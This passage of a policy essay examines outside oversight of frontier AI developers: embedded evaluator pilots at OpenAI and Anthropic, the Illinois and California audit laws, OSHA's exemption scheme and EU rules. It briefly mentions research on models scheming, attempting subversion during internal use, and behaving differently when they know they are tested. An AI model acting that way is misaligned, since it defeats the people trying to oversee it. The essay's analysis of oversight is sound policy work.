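| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | One researcher from each organisation | OpenAI issued the devices | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff, accompanied on site | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | Could not independently disclose the redactions |
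| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic chose METR, which has six people there | Anthropic provides computers and offices, and its criteria rule out financial dependence | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, except for customer data, privileged material and architecture | No veto, but redactions in agreed categories | May say whether redactions were justified |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic chose SecureBio | The same criteria on financial dependence | A narrow investigation of one chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval | Needs the same approval |
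| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI chose Apollo, which sends six people | OpenAI provides tools and computing power | Selected models, data and records, and authorised staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact evidence | May report refused attestations and explain the effect of redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves each person | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | Its own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Will publish its requests and OpenAI's answers |

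The right to report refusals has improved the most. In August METR and Redwood could not reveal what OpenAI had cut from their summary, and three months later OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research and Transluce could describe the limits on their work. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and regards them as essential to its pilot. They place very little burden on a careful company. They also discourage companies from refusing reasonable requests, because customers and journalists will ask why.

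### The distance from an employee's access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. METR wrote in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's pilot would be less extensive than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

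Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any unauthorised employee who approaches it. Few employees will raise a sensitive concern on those terms, and Apollo may most need to hear from those who have already tried to raise one internally.

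Slack messages would also help evaluators, because a formal safety document records what the company decided, while the messages may show who objected, what they knew at the time and how a manager answered. The messages also contain private remarks and trade secrets, so a company has some reason to refuse unrestricted access. It could instead let evaluators search only the channels relevant to their investigation and log every search. This would protect unrelated conversations while still letting evaluators look for disagreements.

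OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said assessors could ask to speak to more employees and get statements from OpenAI about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These replies are compatible with the criticism, because assessors can have deep access to some tools and models and still have much less access than an employee.

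CNA reports that AI companies also fear an evaluator's staff could take proprietary information to rivals. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the danger is real even if everyone is honest. Requiring evaluators to use company devices and secure rooms protects against it without limiting their freedom to criticise. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which should help.

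Before announcing the pilots, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. All three later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

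A dismissed employee may have a grievance, and dismissals can have many causes. But if Korbak lost his job because of what he told the evaluators, his dismissal would damage the pilots more than any restriction in their terms. Even if OpenAI had an unrelated reason, colleagues who don't know it may decide that helping an outsider is dangerous. An evaluator at OpenAI should therefore ask to see the reasons the company recorded at the time, just as a reviewer at Boeing would want to read the file of a unit member whom managers had passed over. OpenAI could also promise in writing not to punish anyone for answering an evaluator's questions honestly.

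Mowshowitz is more generous about the pilots than most of the critics. He welcomes them because the partners are credible, the questions are valuable and OpenAI acted voluntarily, but he says they do not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI's announcement cited the weaker White House Accord and did not mention the pledge.

Anthropic has met its promise more fully, but critics doubt that METR's team is big enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents and still miss some things. John Strand, who owns another security firm, was delighted by the announcement and hoped that other developers would copy it.

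Six people is a large team by the standards of ordinary certification. If each works 220 days a year, they have 1,320 days between them, 110 times the 12 auditor days that ISO/IEC 42006 allots to an AI company with 100 people. But METR's staff have to design their own tests as well as read records, and they are examining a much harder question than whether the company follows its procedures. Krell reasonably proposes that the team should grow as the models become more capable. METR could also list in each report the parts of the safety programme it had no time to examine, so that readers don't assume it approved them.

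Evaluators' working relationships with developers are another difficulty. Apollo and OpenAI have done joint research on training methods meant to stop models from scheming, and on how models behave when they know they are being tested. Apollo's team will already understand OpenAI's methods, but may find it awkward to report that an approach it helped to develop has failed. In a field of a few hundred people, many evaluators will have studied or published with the people they assess. Disclosing these ties would let readers judge them, and an evaluator without such ties could lead the parts of the assessment that concern joint work.

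### What is missing for a certificate

None of these arrangements is a certification scheme, because they have no common criteria, no pass or fail result, and no overseer. Apollo is testing claims about subversion, Transluce is assessing the quality of OpenAI's tests, and SecureBio is reading one chapter of a report. Even if all three were satisfied, a customer could not conclude that OpenAI was safer than Anthropic or that either company's safety unit had enough authority.

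Apollo's method could supply part of what is missing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or disprove specific safety claims by developers and publish the result. A claim such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use" is precise enough to be disproved, unlike many promises in safety frameworks. To turn such claims into certification criteria, someone other than the developer would have to decide which ones every developer must make. Otherwise a company could choose only those it was confident of passing. Someone would also have to decide beforehand what happens if a claim proves false. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on decisions.

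Nobody checks the evaluators. The board committee that receives Transluce's findings oversees OpenAI and has no authority over Transluce. If METR overlooked an important record at Anthropic, no other body would have the access to notice, and none could withdraw METR's recognition as an evaluator. A company could replace an evaluator it disliked, but the public has no such power over one that is too lenient.

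The AI Evaluator Forum has begun to set common rules with AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot in its final report. If Apollo and METR did the same, readers could compare who paid for each assessment, what the evaluator could see and who controlled publication, without piecing the terms together from several announcements. Such disclosures could also help a future overseer decide which evaluations to re-examine.

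AEF-1 covers the conditions of an evaluation and does not set a required level of safety for developers. Evaluators could therefore conclude that a developer's safety programme is poor in an evaluation that fully meets the standard. Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027. Under GovAI's proposed three-month interval, the first report on METR's work at Anthropic would be due at about the same time.

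## Legal duties to be reviewed, and what passing is worth in court

OpenAI and Anthropic let in their embedded evaluators voluntarily. Legislators who want outside review to depend less on a company's goodwill can require it, as Illinois has done. They can instead leave it voluntary and reward developers that pass, for example with protection from lawsuits, which California considered in 2025. Or they can regulate the reviewers and give developers little or no legal reward for hiring one, which is roughly what California enacted in 2026.

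### Compulsory audits in Illinois

On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the act. The audits begin on 1 January 2028.

The duty falls on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that crosses these thresholds later has 90 days before the duty applies. It must then hire an auditor every year.

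The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the main section of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. That section requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, to publish a report with each new model, and not to mislead anyone about its compliance. The framework must also cover risks from models that only the company's staff use, so an auditor in Illinois could examine the kind of internal work that led to the Hugging Face attack.

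The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior people responsible for them. This is close to a review of the safety unit. An auditor who found that the head of safety had no power to delay a release would have good grounds to report it.

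But the act doesn't specify how demanding a safety framework must be. It lists ten subjects, such as how the developer sets danger thresholds and protects unreleased models from theft, and lets the developer decide what to promise on each. The audit is therefore mainly what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review, and a developer can still make it easier to pass by promising less.

### Who audits, and who reads the report

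The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prohibit shareholdings and success fees, but the auditor still has a reason to please the developer, which may hire it again next year. It is also unclear whether a large consulting contract would count as a financial interest, which matters for firms such as Accenture that sell other services to the industry.

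Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that few candidates will have both backgrounds. Accountants may not understand the models, and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. The law firm advises developers to start looking for auditors now.

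The developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but an auditor without notes or copies will struggle to defend a disputed finding a year later, and an overseer would have little to re-examine.

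Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. Such a rule would have helped readers of the Facebook privacy assessments. However, the developer writes the summary, and the state receives the same redacted copy as the public. Under the text the Illinois Senate passed, the attorney general may request access to the report, but the developer's redactions apply there too. The FTC, by contrast, could read the full assessment of Facebook. The Illinois text mentions unredacted reports in the state's possession, so officials presumably expect to obtain some by other means, such as an investigation.

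Only the attorney general can enforce the act. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens cannot sue under the act. These are small sums for the companies concerned. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. Brundage and colleagues put the price of an AAL-2 review at $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in penalties than it saved in fees.

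Few large developers would openly defy the law to save $1 million, since the publicity would cost them more. The low penalty matters more for less visible failures, such as withholding a file from the auditor or hiring the most lenient firm available. Although the act doesn't mention it, if a published report lists a serious deviation and the model later injures someone, the victim's lawyer will probably use the report as evidence of carelessness.

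Developers cannot easily avoid the duty by leaving the state, because it also applies to companies that merely offer their models there. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that Illinois, California and New York have together created a de facto national standard. However, only Illinois sets the standard for audits.

### California's first idea: a defence in court

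State senator Jerry McNerney introduced a very different bill, SB 813, in California in 2025. Under its first version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product then injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been an affirmative defence. Even a negligent defendant would have won by proving that the product was certified. The only exception was intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

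Supporters thought the bill would give developers a reason to accept strict standards without a government agency having to write them. A group of academics and other AI experts argued that the technology changes too fast for ordinary regulation, and that independent experts could update standards more quickly while still answering to the state. In *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, Reason Foundation liked the voluntary approach but warned legislators to be careful about who would certify that companies were making a genuine effort.

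The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) was much more critical. In its example, a company buys a certified system for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer under the bill. The bill would even have given the company a reason not to investigate the problems, because evidence that it knew about them might help prove intentional misconduct.

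The defence also weakens the financial case for taking precautions. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million to cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If the developer has to pay for the harm it causes, the precaution saves it $5 million on average, so it should spend the money. With a complete defence, the precaution saves it nothing in damages. The developer will then take the precaution only if its certifier or customers demand it, or its managers think it is right.

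A supporter could reply that the certifier would require the precaution. That answer is reasonable for well-understood dangers, where an expert can list the precautions in advance. It is much weaker for frontier AI, where developers often discover a danger after the certifier has written the standard. Liability has limits too, because a company with $5 billion cannot pay for $200 billion of damage. But the legal defence for certified developers would also have covered accidents they could easily afford.

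The committee feared that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. Fathom, the group sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified. The bill's only penalty for a certifier that approved a dangerous product was the loss of its designation. Critics also noted that the bill required the attorney general to designate at least one certifier, apparently even if no applicant was good enough.

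Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, made perhaps the best practical objection to the bill. Courts already let a company argue that it followed a respected safety standard, so a certificate based on a good standard would help a careful developer without any new law. The bill's defence would make the most difference when the standard was poor. Business groups opposed the bill for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce found terms such as "heightened care" too vague, and TechNet, a technology trade association, preferred existing standards bodies such as ISO.

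In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified product had taken due care until someone introduced evidence to the contrary. This would have been a much smaller reward, because the injured person in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove that the defendant was careless, and a presumption that ends once contrary evidence is introduced changes fairly little. The presumption also protected only developers, whereas the original defence covered the companies that used their products. A later version dropped the presumption, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

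### What California enacted

The governor signed a much more modest SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide which AI auditors may call themselves independent verification organisations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish application requirements and criteria for designation, and develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, poor records, misleading audit reports and cybersecurity lapses.

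The law defines an audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. This definition fits a safety programme better than it fits a model. An IVO must also show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, which certifiers of management systems often lack.

The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge a developer "reasonable market rates" but may not let its fee depend on the result. California, like Illinois, therefore lets developers pay their own auditors. Neither state assigns auditors to developers or pays for a second team to repeat a sample of audits.

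Nobody has to hire an IVO, and an IVO need not carry out compliance audits to register with the agency. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application. The law doesn't require it to report how many audits it performed, how many developers failed or what it found. Without that information, the agency will have trouble noticing an IVO that passes every developer.

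The benefit in court is also small. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A judge or jury may consider the audit and still find the developer negligent. This is close to what Consumer Attorneys of California said courts could already do.

The clause refers only to an audit having been performed, whatever the result, so an injured person could presumably cite an audit that found serious faults. A developer that expects criticism therefore has some reason to avoid an audit or ask for an informal review instead. The clause also requires the audit to follow a standard identified under the law, but most of the law concerns auditors' qualifications. An earlier version would have created a commission to write safety standards for AI systems, but the final one did not. Courts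 may have to decide which audits qualify.

The new clause at least preserves most of the incentive to take precautions. The developer in the earlier example could spend $2 million to reduce its expected damages by $5 million. If a favourable audit halved the victims' chance of winning, the precaution would still save the developer $2.5 million on average, which is more than it costs.

### A registry of auditors

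The governor signed a companion law, AB 1405, at the same time. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct the audits covered by the law without registering. Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

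The digest mentions no test of an auditor's skill. Registration mainly lets customers identify an auditor and gives them somewhere to complain, while designation as an IVO is meant to show competence. Customers may easily confuse the two, particularly when a firm advertises that it is "registered with the State of California".

The legislature also weakened one of the rules on independence. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of finishing an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apparently start negotiating the day after signing the report. The law also forbids an audit if the auditor has any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity, but it is hard to prove that an auditor was hoping for a job if they never said so.

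The agency estimated that running the July 2025 version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this, but it would be a serious burden for a small non-profit. The fees would be much lower if hundreds of firms registered, which is possible because the law covers audits of many kinds of AI.

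California legislators repeatedly tried to require AI audits before they moved to regulate auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several bills that lost their audit requirements, including SB 53, the state's main law on frontier AI. Opponents of AB 1405 had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards for the auditors themselves. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how. The two laws should remove that objection, and the response to the next bill that requires audits will show whether it was the opponents' real reason.

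### Exemption from routine inspections

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rewards unusually good safety management differently, by exempting workplaces from routine inspections. Employers apply to its Voluntary Protection Programs, created in 1982, and OSHA staff visit each site before approving it. OSHA still investigates deaths, serious accidents and formal complaints at approved sites.

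The reward spares the employer surprise visits, gives it a public mark of approval, and lets OSHA send its inspectors to workplaces that seem more dangerous. If OSHA chooses well, the same number of inspectors should prevent more injuries. Hospitals that choose private accreditation over state inspection make a similar exchange.

But an exemption also removes a way of discovering that the approval was a mistake. A good site may change its managers or cut its maintenance budget, and OSHA may not hear about it until someone is hurt. Workers can complain, but they may not if they fear for their jobs.

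*OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (GAO, 2009) found serious weaknesses in how OSHA ran the programme. The number of approved sites had more than doubled in five years. GAO reviewed the files of 30 sites where workers had died and found no record of what the programme's staff had done in response. Some sites stayed in the programme even though OSHA had found serious violations connected with a death. OSHA had also set no goals or measures for judging whether the programme worked, and a study it commissioned was unreliable because of its design and low response rates.

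These findings show that an agency that wants a programme to grow may be slow to expel its members. OSHA had praised these employers as models, so removing one also meant admitting that it had misjudged the employer. The findings don't show that approved sites were more dangerous than others. The 30 sites were chosen because someone had died there, so they don't represent approved sites in general, and a large workplace can have a death despite good management.

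Exempting approved sites from inspection also gives up a safety benefit, since randomly assigned inspections reduced injuries in California workplaces. An agency could keep much of that benefit by still inspecting a random tenth of its approved sites each year. Each site would then have about a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^5) of at least one visit over five years, which should be enough to keep most managers attentive.

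An exemption from inspections would be worth little to AI developers now, because no American agency routinely inspects them. Legislators who want to reward certified developers would have to either offer something else, such as government contracts or protection in court, or introduce routine inspections and make them less frequent for certified developers.

### Where a company may still assess itself

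New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Neither it nor California's SB 53 requires an independent audit, but both make developers describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins points out that developers write this policy themselves. A developer could probably meet the requirement by writing "we consult outside experts where appropriate".

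The European Union's AI Act also relies heavily on self-assessment. For most uses it classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, the supplier may check its own compliance. Some biometric systems need assessment by an independent "notified body" if the supplier has not fully applied recognised standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often require a notified body's assessment.

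The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers may do the testing themselves. But the European Commission's AI Office also has the power, which no company can withdraw, to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf.

| Law | Outside review of large frontier developers | Maximum penalty |
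|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A compliance audit every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 | None, but developers must describe their use of third parties | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | None, but developers must describe their use of third parties | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | None routinely, but the AI Office may carry out its own evaluation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

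For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum fine would be $600 million, or 200 times the highest penalty in Illinois. The EU requires less outside review than Illinois but can punish violations far more severely. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a good law needs both outside review and severe penalties, since honest audits changed polluters' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act.

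The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the act. It is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use it to show that it complies with the law. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to having independent outsiders evaluate models that may pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A developer may skip the outside evaluation only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

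The second exception is understandable, given how few evaluators there are, but it could become a loophole, because a developer can easily deter evaluators by offering poor access or a low fee. The outside evaluators also assess the model, while the developer itself assesses whether it has followed its safety framework, which is what an Illinois auditor will examine.

### Promises and proposals in Washington

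On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. They promised to maintain internal controls, make a board committee responsible for them and hire an external auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

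An external auditor and a board committee are sensible, and resemble what American law has required of listed companies since Enron. But that law also specifies what an auditor must do, and a regulator inspects the auditors. The accord provides for neither, so a company could satisfy it by hiring an accounting firm to read its policies.

A broken promise can still have legal consequences. If a company told customers that an outsider had audited its safety controls when nobody had, a regulator could accuse it of deception, as California accuses OpenAI over other public statements. But the accusation can succeed only if the promise is specific enough to prove false.

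In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a stricter federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft with no legal force. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would check compliance and judge whether the developer's framework and governance were adequate, making it harder for a company to pass by promising little.

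The draft would also have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license the IVOs, set rules on their conflicts of interest, receive their results and suspend those that broke the rules. The centre could refer a developer to the attorney general. The committee's summary does not mention repeat audits, so the centre might still depend on what the IVOs chose to report.

A federal law of this kind could replace the audit in Illinois. SB 315 lets developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state finds that the federal document requires independent audits at least as strict as its own. The White House Accord would have difficulty meeting that condition, because it sets no detailed requirements for the auditor. Unless Congress passes something stricter, auditors will begin work under the Illinois law in January 2028, when California's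 criteria for IVOs are due and a year before California's registry must open.
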